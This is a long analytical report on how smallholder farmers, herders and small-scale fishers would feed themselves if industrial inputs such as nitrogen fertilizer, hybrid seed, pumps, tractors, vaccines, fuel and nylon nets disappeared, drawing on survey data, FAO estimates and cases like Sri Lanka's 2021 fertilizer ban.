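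Specialising in a cash crop often leaves farmers better fed. Dzanku and colleagues cite 1988 work by Kennedy and Cogill in which sugarcane growers bought food and were better nourished than subsistence farmers. A family with 2 hectares of cane could feed itself by growing maize and beans instead if it had to, but a survey of food purchases would wrongly count it as unable to.

The argument fails for families whose plots can support them only through trade. In densely settled areas with good markets, Frelat and colleagues estimated that about 0.4 hectares could provide enough food and cash for a family equivalent to 4.4 adult men. If that family planted only maize, harvested 1.5 tonnes per hectare and lost 15 percent in storage, it would have about 1,100 kilocalories a day per adult man, less than half of what it needs. It eats adequately now because it can sell vegetables or coffee and buy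 more grain than its plot could grow.

Cash-crop families with enough land would still need food until they could harvest a food crop. A cotton or tobacco grower could plant maize at the next rains, if seed were available, and harvest it a few months later. A coffee or cocoa grower would first have to clear some of the trees by hand. A family that normally buys its grain is unlikely to have several months' supply in store.

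## How much do small farmers depend on fertilizer, bought seed, fuel and machines?

Most small farms in China and India depend on at least one industrial input, usually nitrogen fertilizer, and many also need pumps or hired machines. Small farms in sub-Saharan Africa use much less. If the inputs stopped, African farmers would probably lose a smaller share of their harvest, but their yields are already low. A typical Chinese farm household could lose half its harvest and still have enough grain, while a Malawian household that already runs short could not get by if it lost a fifth.

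The African row of the table below comes mostly from surveys of about 22,500 farm households in six countries between 2010 and 2012. The other rows are approximate and describe whole regions or countries, so they include large farms.

| Region | Synthetic nitrogen per hectare | Seed | Pesticide | Pumped irrigation | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | About 10 kg | 24–41% of maize growers buy seed | 3–33% of farms, by country | Rare; about 5% of farms irrigate at all | About 1% of farms own a tractor |
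| India | About 120 kg | Hybrid maize, cotton and millet; much saved rice and wheat | Light on grain, heavy on cotton | Very common | Just under half of field work |
| China | About 180 kg | Nearly all maize and about half of rice is hybrid | Heavy | Common in the north | About three quarters of ploughing, planting and harvesting |
| Southeast Asia | About 60 kg, far more in Viet Nam | Mostly saved rice; hybrid maize | Heavy on rice in some countries | Small pumps in the deltas, canals elsewhere | Hired two-wheel tractors and harvesters |
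| Latin America | About 50 kg, mostly on large farms | Mostly saved maize, beans and potatoes on small farms | Heavy on export crops | Rare on small farms | Common on large farms; hoes and oxen in the highlands |

Latin America's averages are the least informative about small farmers because they combine Brazilian soybean estates with Guatemalan maize plots.

### Differences within Africa

The use of fertilizer and other farm chemicals varies widely between and within African countries, which averages for the continent don't show. In the 2010–2012 surveys, 77 percent of farm households in Malawi used synthetic fertilizer, compared with 56 percent in Ethiopia, 41 percent in Nigeria, 17 percent in both Niger and Tanzania, and 3 percent in Uganda. Ethiopian farms applied 45 kilograms of fertilizer per hectare on average, but farms in five of the country's regions applied less than 10. The share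 of Ethiopian households using farm chemicals ranged from zero to half, depending on the region.

Few farms combine several inputs. Even among Ethiopian households that used fertilizer, improved seed or irrigation, fewer than 4 percent used all three. An African farmer who buys fertilizer may still plant saved seed and dig with a hoe.

Later surveys show how quickly input use can change. FAO's *Adoption of farm inputs, mechanization, irrigation and gender gaps in sub-Saharan Africa* compares 21 surveys from 2009 to 2017. In Malawi, the share of crop-growing households using improved seed rose from 27 percent in 2011 to 53 percent in 2013, then fell to 29 percent in 2017 as a government subsidy reached fewer people. Many Malawian farmers therefore stopped using improved seed within four years but kept farming. In Tanzania, the share rose from 21 percent in 2009 to 52 percent in 2015. "Improved"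 seed includes hybrids, but also ordinary varieties that farmers can replant without a loss.

The poorest farmers use the least of these inputs. In Ethiopia in 2016, 17 percent of small-scale producers used improved seed, compared with 34 percent of other farmers. Use can also vary widely between inputs in the same country. In Nigeria in 2018–19, farmers used synthetic fertilizer on 43 percent of plots but improved seed on only 9 percent, according to *Climate variability, agricultural technologies adoption, and productivity in rural Nigeria*.

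Irrigation estimates also depend on which seasons a survey covers. The older surveys found that 0.4 percent of Malawian farms irrigated in the rainy season, while FAO's figure for 2013, which covers the whole year, is 22 percent. Dry-season gardens probably account for much of the gap, and many of them need only a watering can.

### The first harvest without fertilizer

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Decaying organic matter in the soil supplies some each year, and fertilizer adds more. AsiaOne's *Iran war fertiliser squeeze could spell trouble for next year's grain harvests* (2026) notes that farmers can cut phosphate and potash without losing yield immediately. Nitrogen is different because many crops need a new application each season.

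Losing fertilizer would reduce harvests modestly on most African farms, and not at all on those that use none. *Maize yield responsiveness and profitability of fertilizer*, which uses national surveys from six African countries, estimates that each extra kilogram of nitrogen adds 4 to 7 kilograms of maize in most of them, and 15 to 20 in Ghana and Uganda. In the 2010–2012 surveys, households that used fertilizer applied about 37 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. At the 4-to-7-kilogram response, they would lose roughly 150 to 260 kilograms of maize per hectare without it, or 10 to 17 percent of a 1.5-tonne harvest.

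Asian farms would lose more. In trials, irrigated rice grown without nitrogen fertilizer for one season often still yielded around two thirds of the usual crop. Flooded rice does comparatively well because microbes in the water and mud take nitrogen from the air. Wheat and maize get less nitrogen this way. The head of Yara, a large fertilizer company, claimed that some crops would lose half their yield in the first season, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *Strait of Hormuz crisis exposes fertilizer supply risks and food security pressures*. He has a financial interest in fertilizer sales, and "some crops" is vague, but the figure is plausible for heavily fertilized maize.

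### Later harvests

Yields would keep falling as crops used up the nitrogen left in the soil. FAO's *Cropland nutrient balance* gives a rough idea of how far. It estimates that Asian fields received 95 kilograms more nitrogen per hectare in 2023 than the harvest removed. The harvest removed 45 percent of the nitrogen supplied, so the total supply was about 173 kilograms per hectare, of which 78 went into the harvest.

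FAO's totals for the past decade imply that fertilizer provides about 65 percent of the nitrogen supplied to Asia's cropland. Without it, manure, nitrogen-fixing plants, rain and seed would provide about 60 kilograms per hectare. If crops still captured 45 percent of that, the harvest would contain 27 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, about a third of what it does now. But crops usually capture a larger share when nitrogen is scarce. If they captured 68 percent, as crops in Africa do, the harvest would contain 41 kilograms per hectare, or just over half of what it does now.

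This calculation leaves out important changes. Farmers could plant more beans and use human waste as manure, as Chinese farmers did for centuries, but they would have less animal manure if they stopped feeding grain to pigs and chickens. In Asia, a long-run fall of a half to two thirds seems possible without better soil management, and a smaller fall with it.

By the same method, Africa's fields received about 41 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, including about 15 from fertilizer. Egypt and South Africa raise this average, so most African smallholders have less fertilizer than that to lose. But their soils are worse off for other nutrients. African harvests in 2023 removed about twice as much potassium as the fields received, and 24 percent more phosphorus.

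*Crop yields fail to rise in smallholder farming systems in sub-Saharan Africa* (Wollburg, Bentze and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 55,000 farms in six countries from 2008 to 2019 and found no growth in productivity. Its preferred estimate, after accounting for inputs and weather, was a fall of 3.5 percent a year. The decline came largely from Nigeria, and without that country the trend was indistinguishable from zero. Poor soil may already be holding African farmers back, but the study doesn't show that soil exhaustion caused the decline.

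FAO concludes in its 2025 report that small farmers in Asia seem better able than those in Africa to make up for degraded land, largely because they use more inputs. Without purchased fertilizer, the condition of their soil would matter much more.

### Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban

Sri Lanka came close to a nationwide test of farming without synthetic fertilizer and pesticides. In spring 2021 its government banned imports of both and told farmers to switch to organic methods at once. It lifted most of the ban that November, after protests, but the main rice season had already begun and fertilizer was scarce and expensive.

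By official estimates, Sri Lankan farmers harvested about 5.1 million tonnes of unmilled rice in 2021 and 3.4 million in 2022, a fall of about a third. Most of the effect of the ban on fertilizer imports appeared in 2022, because farmers had harvested the main 2021 crop before the ban and still had fertilizer in store.

The lack of fertilizer explains only part of the fall. The ban also covered weedkillers, and Sri Lanka ran short of foreign currency in 2022, so farmers queued for diesel for their tractors and pumps. But farmers did get some nitrogen, partly through emergency shipments from India, so a complete stop could have been worse.

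Sri Lanka's combined shortage of fertilizer, pesticide and fuel is quite useful as evidence about a loss of industry, since all three would run out together. The fall of a third is also close to what the Asian trials suggest for a first season without nitrogen. But Sri Lanka imported rice to make up for the lost harvest, and its farmers could plan on fertilizer returning. The episode was also too short to show how far yields fall once the soil's nutrient reserves run down.

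### Price shocks since 2021

Fertilizer prices rose sharply in 2021 and again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Prices in Ethiopia reported by Food Security Portal rose 70 percent, from 27,735 birr a tonne in 2020 to 47,150 in 2022. The site gives the rise as 170 percent, which does not match its own prices. *Fertilizer demand and profitability amid global fuel–food–fertilizer crisis* (2025) found that fertilizer use and yields of maize, teff and wheat had been rising in Ethiopia until the crises interrupted the trend.

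When African farmers could not get enough fertilizer, most used less rather than giving it up. *Smallholder farming, fertilizer use, and the polycrisis period* (Amankwah, Ambel and colleagues, 2025) followed over 16,000 farm households in six countries from 2018 to 2024. The share of farmers using fertilizer stayed fairly stable overall, but 47 percent could not get as much as they wanted. On average, these farmers used less than half the amount they wanted, mainly because they could not afford more. Poorer households were more likely to stop using it altogether.

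*Fertilizer Price Shocks in Smallholder Agriculture* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that when fertilizer was expensive, farmers spread it more thinly or over a smaller area, and some sold assets or borrowed money to buy it. Selling assets or borrowing would not help if there were no fertilizer to buy. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) says that many African countries had little fertilizer available at the start of recent seasons, so farmers there cut back or went without.

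A second shock began in late February 2026, when the war with Iran nearly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. About a third of the world's traded urea, the most common nitrogen fertilizer, normally comes from the Gulf. AsiaOne reported that India paid nearly twice as much for urea as it had two months before. Grain prices were also much lower than in 2022, which left farmers with less money for fertilizer.

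The timing of a shortage can matter as much as its size. NDTV's *US-Iran War Triggers Global Fertiliser Shortage, Could Make Food Costlier* reports that Ethiopia gets more than 90 percent of its nitrogen fertilizer from the Gulf, and that supplies had not arrived when planting began. A crop that misses nitrogen early may not recover even if the fertilizer comes later. By May, African Development Bank and World Bank officials were calling the situation in Africa a fertilizer emergency, according to the fertilizer development organisation IFDC (2026).

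*Middle East crisis* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites a July World Trade Organization report that described the trade as "severely disrupted". The strait was still closed in September, when IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) described a mixed picture for prices and supplies. It is too early to measure the effect on harvests. The shock only partly resembles a loss of industry, because factories outside the Gulf still run and many farms had fertilizer in store.

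### Replanting hybrid seed

Breeders make a hybrid by crossing inbred lines, which they have self-pollinated until the plants within each line are nearly identical. These lines yield poorly, but their hybrid offspring grow vigorously because a healthy version of a gene from one parent usually makes up for a weak version from the other. When the hybrids breed with each other, some of their offspring inherit two weak versions of the same gene, and yields fall.

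A standard formula predicts the yield of the replanted maize:

next yield = H − (H − P) / n

Here H is the hybrid's yield, P is the average yield of its inbred parent lines and n is the number of parent lines. If the hybrid yields 5 tonnes per hectare and its parent lines average 2 tonnes, replanted grain yields 3.5 tonnes when there are two parent lines, a loss of 30 percent, and 4.25 tonnes when there are four, a loss of 15 percent.

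Maize should lose little more after that if the farmer saves seed from many plants, because maize plants mostly pollinate their neighbours and the mixture of genes stays fairly stable. Replanted hybrid rice keeps losing vigour for several generations because rice mostly pollinates itself. But there is less to lose with rice, since hybrids usually yield only 15 to 20 percent more than a good ordinary variety.

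Farmers who plant ordinary rice or wheat can replant saved seed for years with almost no loss, as can most African maize growers who don't buy seed. Few Chinese maize growers still keep an ordinary variety, so they would have a harder time, though replanting hybrid grain would give them a usable crop. Seed is therefore a smaller problem than nitrogen, as long as hungry families don't eat it before planting.

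### What a pump waters

Pumps matter most in India, where farmers draw water from more than 20 million wells and tube wells. A tube well is a narrow pipe sunk into water-bearing ground, with an electric or diesel pump to lift the water. A small pump might deliver 10 litres a second, or 288 cubic metres in an eight-hour day. Rice in dry weather needs about 100 cubic metres per hectare each day, so a pump this size can water nearly 3 hectares.

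A person could irrigate very little land by hand. A strong adult working steadily for six hours can lift about 10 cubic metres of water from a depth of 10 metres, enough for a tenth of a hectare of rice. A pair of oxen might lift enough for half a hectare. Winter wheat needs about a quarter as much water per day as rice, so one adult could keep about 0.4 hectares of it alive, but would have little time for other work.

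These figures assume an open well. Most tube wells are too narrow for a bucket, and in parts of Punjab and Haryana the water is so deep that older wells have gone dry. India has several hundred thousand solar pumps that would keep working for some years, but only a few for every hundred wells.

Without irrigation pumps, farmers in eastern India and Bangladesh could still grow rice in the monsoon, but they would lose much of their dry-season crop. Farmers in Punjab would probably have to replace rice with millet or other dryland crops. In sub-Saharan Africa, irrigated fields yield about 90 percent more than nearby rain-fed ones, but so few smallholders irrigate that the total loss would be small.

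### Replacing tractors and weedkillers

A tractor can plough a hectare in a few hours. A pair of oxen needs about a week, and one adult with a hoe needs around 60 days. Two adults with hoes can prepare about a hectare in a month, which may be all the time they have before planting.

The average Chinese farm has about 0.6 hectares, small enough that two adults could dig it by hand in 18 days. They would then also have to plant, weed, harvest and thresh by hand. Many of the people still farming in China are over 55, and hired machine crews now do work that their children used to do. Adults doing this work by hand also need far more than the 2,100 kilocalories a day used in the food test, so some of the harvest would have to cover the difference.

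India still has working oxen, but far too few to plough all its cropland. Its 2019 livestock census counted about 47 million male cattle, including calves, around 30 percent fewer than in 2012. If 30 million of them could pull a plough, they would make 15 million pairs, or one pair for every 11 farms. If each pair prepared 2 to 3 hectares in time for planting, together they could prepare 30 to 45 million of the roughly 140 million hectares that Indian farmers sow. Cows and buffaloes could pull ploughs too, but farmers would need time to train them and carpenters to make the yokes.

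China has about 100 million cattle, but farmers keep most of them for beef and milk. Farmers still use working animals mainly in the hilly south-west, where machines are hard to get onto the terraces. Ethiopia is much better prepared to plough without tractors, because about four in five farm households in the 2011–12 survey ploughed with their own, hired or borrowed animals.

Pesticides would probably matter less to staple crops than nitrogen or water, although outbreaks of pests or disease could ruin individual districts. Pests, weeds and diseases already destroy about 30 percent of potential yields worldwide. Farmers who rely on weedkiller would have to pull weeds by hand in the same season that they were learning to manage without other inputs. Losses would continue after the harvest. In the older surveys, 63 percent of maize growers in Uganda and 49 percent in Tanzania sprayed or smoked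 their stored grain. Without bought insecticide, farmers could still use smoke.

### Whether Chinese and Indian farms could still feed their households

China and India have more than half of the world's farms, so their dependence on industrial inputs affects the total more than Africa's does. Survival depends on how much grain each household has left, which can still be enough after a large percentage loss. The table shows how much land a household would need if it grew one grain crop a year, using the household sizes and storage losses from earlier sections. The starting yields are round numbers.

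| Household | Land needed at current yield | If yield falls by half | If yield falls by two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 3 people, 6 tonnes per hectare | 0.13 hectares | 0.26 hectares | 0.39 hectares |
| India, 4.5 people, 3 tonnes per hectare | 0.39 hectares | 0.77 hectares | 1.16 hectares |

An average Chinese farm of 0.6 hectares would pass even in the last column if the household planted most of its land with grain. Many farms are smaller, though, and some grow fruit or vegetables instead. Still, heavy fertilizer use in China seems to matter more for feeding the people who buy the surplus than for the farmers' own survival.

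India's farms could withstand a much smaller fall in yields. The country's 2015–16 agricultural census found that about two thirds of farms were under 1 hectare, and that these averaged 0.38 hectares. A farm of that size can now just about feed 4.5 people from one crop. If yields halved, it would feed about two. A second crop in the same year could close the gap, but in much of India the second crop depends on pumped water.

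## Could herding peoples live from their animals alone?

Most herding households own too few animals to live from them alone. In four African studies, 11 to 44 percent of households had enough animals per person, and the 44 percent figure is based on the assumption that families also grew and bought grain. Herders would still have some advantages over farmers after a loss of industry. Their animals can reach water without fuel, and the herds live mostly on land too dry or too cold for crops.

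### How many people live by herding?

Johnsen, Niamir-Fuller and colleagues (2019), in *A case of benign neglect*, found estimates of the world's pastoralists ranging from 22 million to 500 million. Some publicity for the United Nations' 2026 International Year of Rangelands and Pastoralists uses the highest figure, including *New report makes the investment case for the world's rangelands* (2026), a press release from the UN's convention on desertification (UNCCD). FAO's livestock director was more cautious in an interview, *In a world searching for solutions to the interconnected climate* (2026), and called the global data scarce.

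Much of the gap comes from definitions. Land Portal (2023) defines the 500 million as people who get more than half their income from grazing animals over large areas and moving them between pastures. Narrower definitions give a little over 200 million, 37 percent of them in Africa. That would be about 75 million Africans, but the African Union claims 268 million. The higher counts tend to include agro-pastoralists, who also grow crops. UNEP's *We need to safeguard the environmental benefits of pastoralism* also counts ranchers among its 500 million.

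Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Pastoralism* (2021) gives a figure of 200 million people, while Mongabay's *To protect the planet's rangelands, give pastoralists a boost, UN report says* (2024) gives 200 million households. At five people per household, that would be a billion people, so "households" is probably a mistake.

Herders are also hard to count. Census-takers look for families at fixed addresses, but a herding family may be spread over several camps, and the camps move. Later surveys often draw their samples from the census and so miss the same people. In *Making Pastoralists Count* (2019), Wild, Glowacki and colleagues instead used satellite images to find 225 settlements of the Nyangatom in south-west Ethiopia. They took plants growing inside a camp as a sign that its people and animals had left. They give a range of 50 to 217.5 million mobile pastoralists worldwide but call such estimates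 speculative.

Narrow counts of herders are more useful here, because most agro-pastoralists should already be among the people on farms. Adding 500 million herders to the two billion people on small farms would count many people twice. The World Bank's *Prospects for Livestock-Based Livelihoods in Africa's Drylands* estimates that 25 to 41 million people in West and East Africa depend on livestock alone, and another 72 to 94 million combine livestock with crops.

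### How a herd feeds a family

Most of the food herders get from their animals is milk, because a cow can give milk for months without being killed. They usually slaughter old animals and surplus males. Some East African herders, including the Maasai and Turkana, also draw blood from the neck veins of living animals, mostly when milk is short.

Milk is plentiful in the rains and scarce in the dry season. A person living on milk needs roughly 3 litres of cow's milk a day, at about 700 kilocalories a litre. If a cow gives 2 litres a day after her calf has drunk, and one animal in five is in milk, each person needs 1.5 cows in milk and so a herd of about 7.5 cattle. Late in the dry season a cow may give only half a litre, and the same herd would then supply each person with about 525 kilocalories a day, a quarter of what they need.

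Families make up the shortfall with meat, blood, wild plants and grain, and by moving to better pasture. Seasonal journeys can exceed 800 kilometres in the driest areas, according to FAO's livestock director. When the army in Karamoja, north-east Uganda, kept cattle in guarded enclosures and decided where they could graze from 2006 to 2010, milk production fell and more animals died of disease. Armed raiding could confine herds in a similar way if governments lost control.

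### How many animals are enough?

Researchers measure herds in tropical livestock units (TLU), where one unit is an animal weighing 250 kilograms. One head of cattle usually counts as 0.7 units and a sheep or goat as 0.1. According to *Applying livestock thresholds to examine poverty in Karamoja* (2021), early studies in East Africa estimated that a person living from a herd with little trade needed 4 to 5.5 units, or roughly six to seven cattle. The milk calculation above gives 5.25 units.

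The Karamoja study modelled a family of two adults and four children that also grew sorghum and sold animals to buy more. The family needed 22 cattle and 45 goats, or 3.3 units per person. Of the 2,729 households in the survey data, 56.5 percent had less than this.

The table compares this result with two others that the study cites and one from *Wealth, household heterogeneity and livelihood diversification of Fulani pastoralists*. The Fulani figure is the share of households that the Fulani study classed as at least "moderately wealthy". That category starts at 5 units per person, but the study wasn't estimating a survival minimum.

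| Herding area | Units per person | Households with at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| Marsabit, Kenya | 4.5 | 11% |
| Northern Tanzania (Maasai) | 5.5 | 23% |
| Kachia reserve, Nigeria (Fulani) | 5 | 25% |
| Karamoja, Uganda | 3.3, with crops and bought grain | 44% |

These shares may be somewhat too low. The Karamoja survey left out camels and donkeys, and herders who expect aid or distrust the government have reasons to underreport their animals. But total herd sizes also suggest a shortage. The World Bank estimates that the 25 to 41 million people in West and East Africa who live only from livestock have 51 million units, or 1.2 to 2 per person. If each person needs 4 to 5.5 units, those animals could support only 9 to 13 million people, even if no one had more than they needed.

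Livestock ownership is very unequal. The richest 30 percent of households in Karamoja own 69 percent of the livestock, and some of the large herds in Africa's drylands belong to traders and officials who hire herders. If industry stopped, these herders would be with the animals while the owners were in distant towns, so some people who own few animals might do better than the surveys imply.

If 11 to 25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million pastoralists have enough animals to live with little trade, about 20 to 50 million people could live this way. The estimate is weak because the percentages all come from Africa, while more pastoralists live in Asia. It also assumes that herds would stay as large and productive as they are now.

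### Trading animals for grain

Few herders eat only what their animals produce. The South Turkana Ecosystem Project studied nomads in a remote part of north-west Kenya in the 1980s and found that they got about three quarters of their calories from milk, meat and blood, an unusually high share. In Somali parts of Ethiopia, studies by aid agencies have often found that poorer herding households buy half or more of their calories, mainly as grain and sugar.

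Some herders grow part of their own grain. In *Female and male-controlled livestock holdings impact pastoralist food security*, a survey of 196 herding households in Tanzania, about 95 percent had planted at least one crop that year, but 28 percent of the maize failed.

Herders buy grain because its calories are much cheaper than those in meat. Suppose a goat sells for 40 dollars and maize costs 40 cents a kilogram. The sale would pay for 100 kilograms of maize, enough to feed a family of six for four weeks. If the family ate the goat instead, it might get 10 kilograms of meat and offal, enough for a little over one day.

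The amount of grain a herder can buy by selling one animal is called the livestock-to-cereal terms of trade. It tends to fall sharply in a drought, because many herders sell thin animals at once while grain becomes more expensive. If the goat sold for 20 dollars and maize cost 80 cents a kilogram, the family would get 25 kilograms, enough for one week. It would have to sell four times as many goats for the same food, while its herd was already shrinking.

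Without grain trade, even a family that met the Karamoja threshold would go hungry. In the model, the family sells nine goats and two bulls a year to buy sorghum. Eating those animals instead would provide perhaps 400,000 kilocalories, less than a tenth of what six people need in a year. A family with a larger herd could live mostly on milk, but its diet would become less varied. *Climate variability, pastoral and agro-pastoral livestock systems, and human nutrition*, a review of 60 African studies, found that households with more animals tend to eat a wider range of foods, partly because they can buy more plant foods.

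Herders and farmers traded long before lorries, and animals can walk to market, so some of this trade would probably survive. But the grain would have to come from farms within walking distance, and those farms would have less to spare. Somali herders would lose the imported rice and flour they now rely on. Herders with oxen and donkeys might do better than those with only goats, since farmers who had lost their tractors would want animals that could pull a plough.

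### Boreholes and dry-season pasture

Herds need water near their pasture, and in some areas they now get it from deep boreholes with motor pumps. In the Ferlo, a dry region of northern Senegal, herders used to take their cattle to the Senegal River when the ponds dried up. From the 1950s the government drilled boreholes in the Ferlo, which let many herds stay all year.

People could not easily do the work of these pumps by hand. In hot weather, 2,000 cattle drink about 60 cubic metres a day. An adult who could lift 10 cubic metres a day from a 10-metre irrigation well would manage only about 2 from 50 metres, so the herd would need 30 people hauling water full time. Borana herders in southern Ethiopia lift water by hand at their traditional wells, where a line of people passes buckets up to the surface. But those wells are wide enough to climb into, unlike a borehole.

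If the pumps stopped in the dry season, herders would have to leave for rivers and hand-dug wells. Cattle need to drink at least every two or three days in the heat, so they can't graze far from water. Herds would crowd around the remaining water, eat all the nearby grass and begin to starve, even with enough to drink. Camels would do better because they can go a week or more without drinking.

Governments and aid agencies have fitted some boreholes with solar pumps, which would keep working for years until a part failed. That would give herders time to reduce their herds or dig wells where the water was shallow enough. Diesel pumps would run out of fuel within days or weeks. In either case, herders could still use their wet-season pasture, because ponds and streams are full then, but the dry season would limit how many animals they could keep.

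### Vaccines and the lesson of rinderpest

The worst recorded collapse of African herds came from rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle that reached the Horn of Africa in the late 1880s, probably with cattle imported for Italian troops. It spread to southern Africa within about ten years and killed 80 to 90 percent of the cattle in many places. Many Maasai starved or died of smallpox. Farmers in Ethiopia lost their plough oxen during a drought, and the famine that followed may have killed a third of the population, though that figure is very uncertain.

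A loss of industry would probably not bring rinderpest back. Veterinarians eradicated it with vaccines, international bodies declared it gone in 2011, and the virus now survives only in laboratories. Other diseases would still spread, such as contagious pleuropneumonia in cattle and peste des petits ruminants, a relative of rinderpest that kills sheep and goats. Protection from past vaccination would fade quickly as young animals replaced old ones. If herders replaced a third of their goats each year, less than a third of a fully vaccinated flock would remain after three years.

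Herders kept animals for thousands of years without vaccines, and many still use medicinal plants, although these would do little against a virus. The World Bank notes that large epidemics are fairly rare in the drylands because herds are far apart, but that parasites kill many young animals. Losing drugs would therefore be more likely to cause a steady increase in deaths, with an occasional disastrous epidemic, than an immediate collapse. Even a small increase could matter to families near the threshold. In the Karamoja model, a family at the threshold had less than 14 dollars left after buying grain for the year, and cutting animal deaths by a fifth raised that amount sixfold.

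### The drought of 2020 to 2023

Five rainy seasons in a row failed across much of Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia between late 2020 and the end of 2022. More than 13 million animals died, by UN counts. Milk ran short before most of the animals died, and in badly affected areas a herder who sold a goat could buy far less grain than usual. Some Borana families lost nearly all their cattle. Researchers working with the World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated 43,000 excess deaths in Somalia in 2022, about half of them children under five.

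These losses happened while markets were open and aid agencies were delivering food, cash and water by lorry. Without industry, the same drought would almost certainly have killed many more people. Herding families might not face such a drought in the first year, but those who had to live from their animals indefinitely eventually would. They would then have to rebuild their herds from the surviving animals, which can take years with cattle, though goats breed faster.

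### Which herders depend least on markets?

The best-placed herders have many animals per person and ways to get through the season without milk. Mongolia may have the largest such group. The League for Pastoral Peoples' *Accounting for pastoralists in Mongolia* reports over 250,000 herding households and 58 million animals, or about 230 per household. Assuming four people per household, that is 5.8 units per person, even if every camel, horse and cow is counted as a goat. Mongolian herders now sell cashmere and buy flour, but they could eat far more of their own animals. Their winters are cold enough to freeze meat without electricity, though they sometimes kill millions of animals.

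The Nyangatom also seem less exposed than most. They number about 25,000, have a single market town and plant crops near semi-permanent villages, so they have some grain. Somali herders who raise animals for export are more exposed, because they would lose their foreign buyers and their imported food at the same time. They might have plenty of goats for a few months, but eating them would soon use up the breeding females the flock needs to recover.

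## How many people could small-scale fishing feed without fuel and ice?

With the engines, nylon nets and ice they have now, small-scale fisheries catch enough to meet the full energy needs of about 35 million people. Without fuel, the catch might fall by half. Fish would still matter to far more people than it could fully feed, because a small portion supplies protein, fats and minerals that a diet of maize or rice lacks. Most fishers, like most herders, get the bulk of their calories from grain or roots.

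### What the global counts measure

Small-scale fishing means fishing from shore or small boats with simple gear, for sale or home use. Countries define it differently, for example by boat length or engine power, so the same boat can be small-scale in one country and large-scale in another.

The most thorough count is *Illuminating Hidden Harvests* (2023), by FAO, Duke University and WorldFish. It estimates that small-scale fisheries catch 36.9 million tonnes a year, around 40 percent of all wild-caught fish. Local experts in 58 countries and territories compiled catch data for 2013 to 2017, using each country's own definition of small-scale fishing, and the researchers extrapolated from these data to the whole world. *Illuminating the multidimensional contributions of small-scale fisheries* (Basurto, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025), a later journal paper from the same project, gives 37.3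 million tonnes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 53 million.

The project's counts of people come from household and labour surveys in 78 countries, adjusted to 2016. Only some of them are about food.

| Group | Millions of people | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Employed in small-scale fisheries | 60.2 | Income, from part-time or full-time work |
| Fishing or processing fish for subsistence | 52.8 | Food, mainly for the worker's own household |
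| Other members of both groups' households | 378.7 | Neither directly |
| All people at least partly dependent | 491.7 | A mixture of food and income |

Many of the people in the first row would lose their work if trade stopped. Virdin, Basurto and colleagues (2023) found in *Fishing for subsistence constitutes a livelihood safety net* that 23.5 million of them were traders and only 27.5 million caught fish. But a fisher who sells most of the catch counts as employed even if the family eats the rest every day.

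The subsistence figure is the most relevant, but it includes anyone who fished or processed fish for their household at least once in the year. In seven countries with better data, these people spent an average of 4.2 hours a week fishing or processing fish, which is enough for a few good meals but not for a family's whole diet. The subsistence figure is also less reliable than the employment figure, because only 32 of the 78 surveys recorded subsistence fishing, and about a third of the people counted are in China.

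Many people who depend on small-scale fishing are already counted among the two billion people on small farms. In Myanmar, for instance, 90 percent of the people who fished for subsistence worked in agriculture. The 492 million people who depend at least partly on small-scale fishing were closer to one in 15 of the world's people in 2016 than to the one in 12 that Basurto and colleagues report.

### Lakes and rivers

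About a third of the small-scale catch comes from fresh water. Without industry, this catch would probably shrink less than the marine catch, because people with very simple gear already take a larger share of it. The simplest operations take 12.9 percent of the inland small-scale catch but less than 1 percent of the marine small-scale catch, according to FAO, Duke University and WorldFish, which had this information for only part of the total.

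People also eat a larger share of the inland catch than of the marine catch near where it is landed. In countries with data, exports made up about 16 percent of the inland catch and 26 percent of the marine catch. In Laos, 17 percent of the population fished only for subsistence in 2017, and they accounted for nearly everyone in the country's small-scale fisheries.

Official figures almost certainly miss a lot of inland fish. Few governments weigh what families catch in rice fields, ditches and seasonal ponds. Basurto and colleagues call their inland estimate of 12.2 million tonnes conservative because studies that modelled the catch from other kinds of data produced higher estimates.

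The small-scale marine catch of 25.1 million tonnes is about 31 percent of all fish caught at sea. The United Nations' *Small-scale fishing, including subsistence fishing* puts the small-scale share of global landings at roughly 40 percent, but that figure includes freshwater fish.

### Engines and fuel

Most of the world's fishing boats have engines, but most of Africa's probably don't. The table uses 2020 figures from FAO's *Estimate of the global fleet and its regional distribution*. Those figures leave about 600,000 motorised vessels outside Asia, and the number of those in Africa is a rough guess.

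| Region | With engines | Without engines | Motorised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 1.9 million | 815,000 | 70% |
| Africa | Perhaps 250,000 | 702,000 | About a quarter |
| Americas, Europe and Oceania | Perhaps 350,000 | About 50,000 | Nearly 90% |
| World | 2.5 million | About 1.6 million | 62% |

These figures include industrial ships, which all have engines, so the motorised share of small boats is slightly lower. The fleet may have grown since. Lanka Business Online's *Asia drives global aquatic production to record high, powered by aquaculture expansion* reports an FAO estimate of 4.7 million vessels in 2024, but not how many had engines.

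A fishing crew that loses its engine mostly loses range. Suppose the crew will travel for two hours to reach its fishing ground. A motorboat at 20 kilometres an hour can go 40 kilometres in that time, while a paddled canoe at 5 kilometres an hour can go 10. Off a straight coast, the water within reach is a half circle, so its area shrinks from about 2,500 square kilometres to 160, or one sixteenth. A sailing boat that averaged 10 kilometres an hour could reach a quarter of the original area, at least on days with a good wind.

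The catch would fall by less than the fishing area, since shallow coastal water is often richer in fish than the open sea. But it would still fall a lot, because crews with engines catch much more per person than crews without them, and some of the fish they now catch, such as tuna, are often beyond the reach of a canoe.

Switching back to sail would also take time. Many modern fibreglass skiffs are too heavy to paddle far and have no keel or outrigger to keep them upright under sail. The Vezo of south-west Madagascar still fish from sailing outrigger canoes, so they would lose little. A Sri Lankan crew with a fibreglass boat and an outboard motor would need a carpenter, cloth for a sail and probably a lot of practice.

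### Nets without nylon

Nearly all fishing nets are now nylon or another plastic. When nylon gillnets replaced cotton and linen ones in the mid-twentieth century, they often caught at least twice as many fish, partly because thin nylon is harder for fish to see. Nylon also doesn't rot. Fishers with cotton nets had to dry them after use and soak them in bark extract every few weeks, and even then the nets might last only a season or two.

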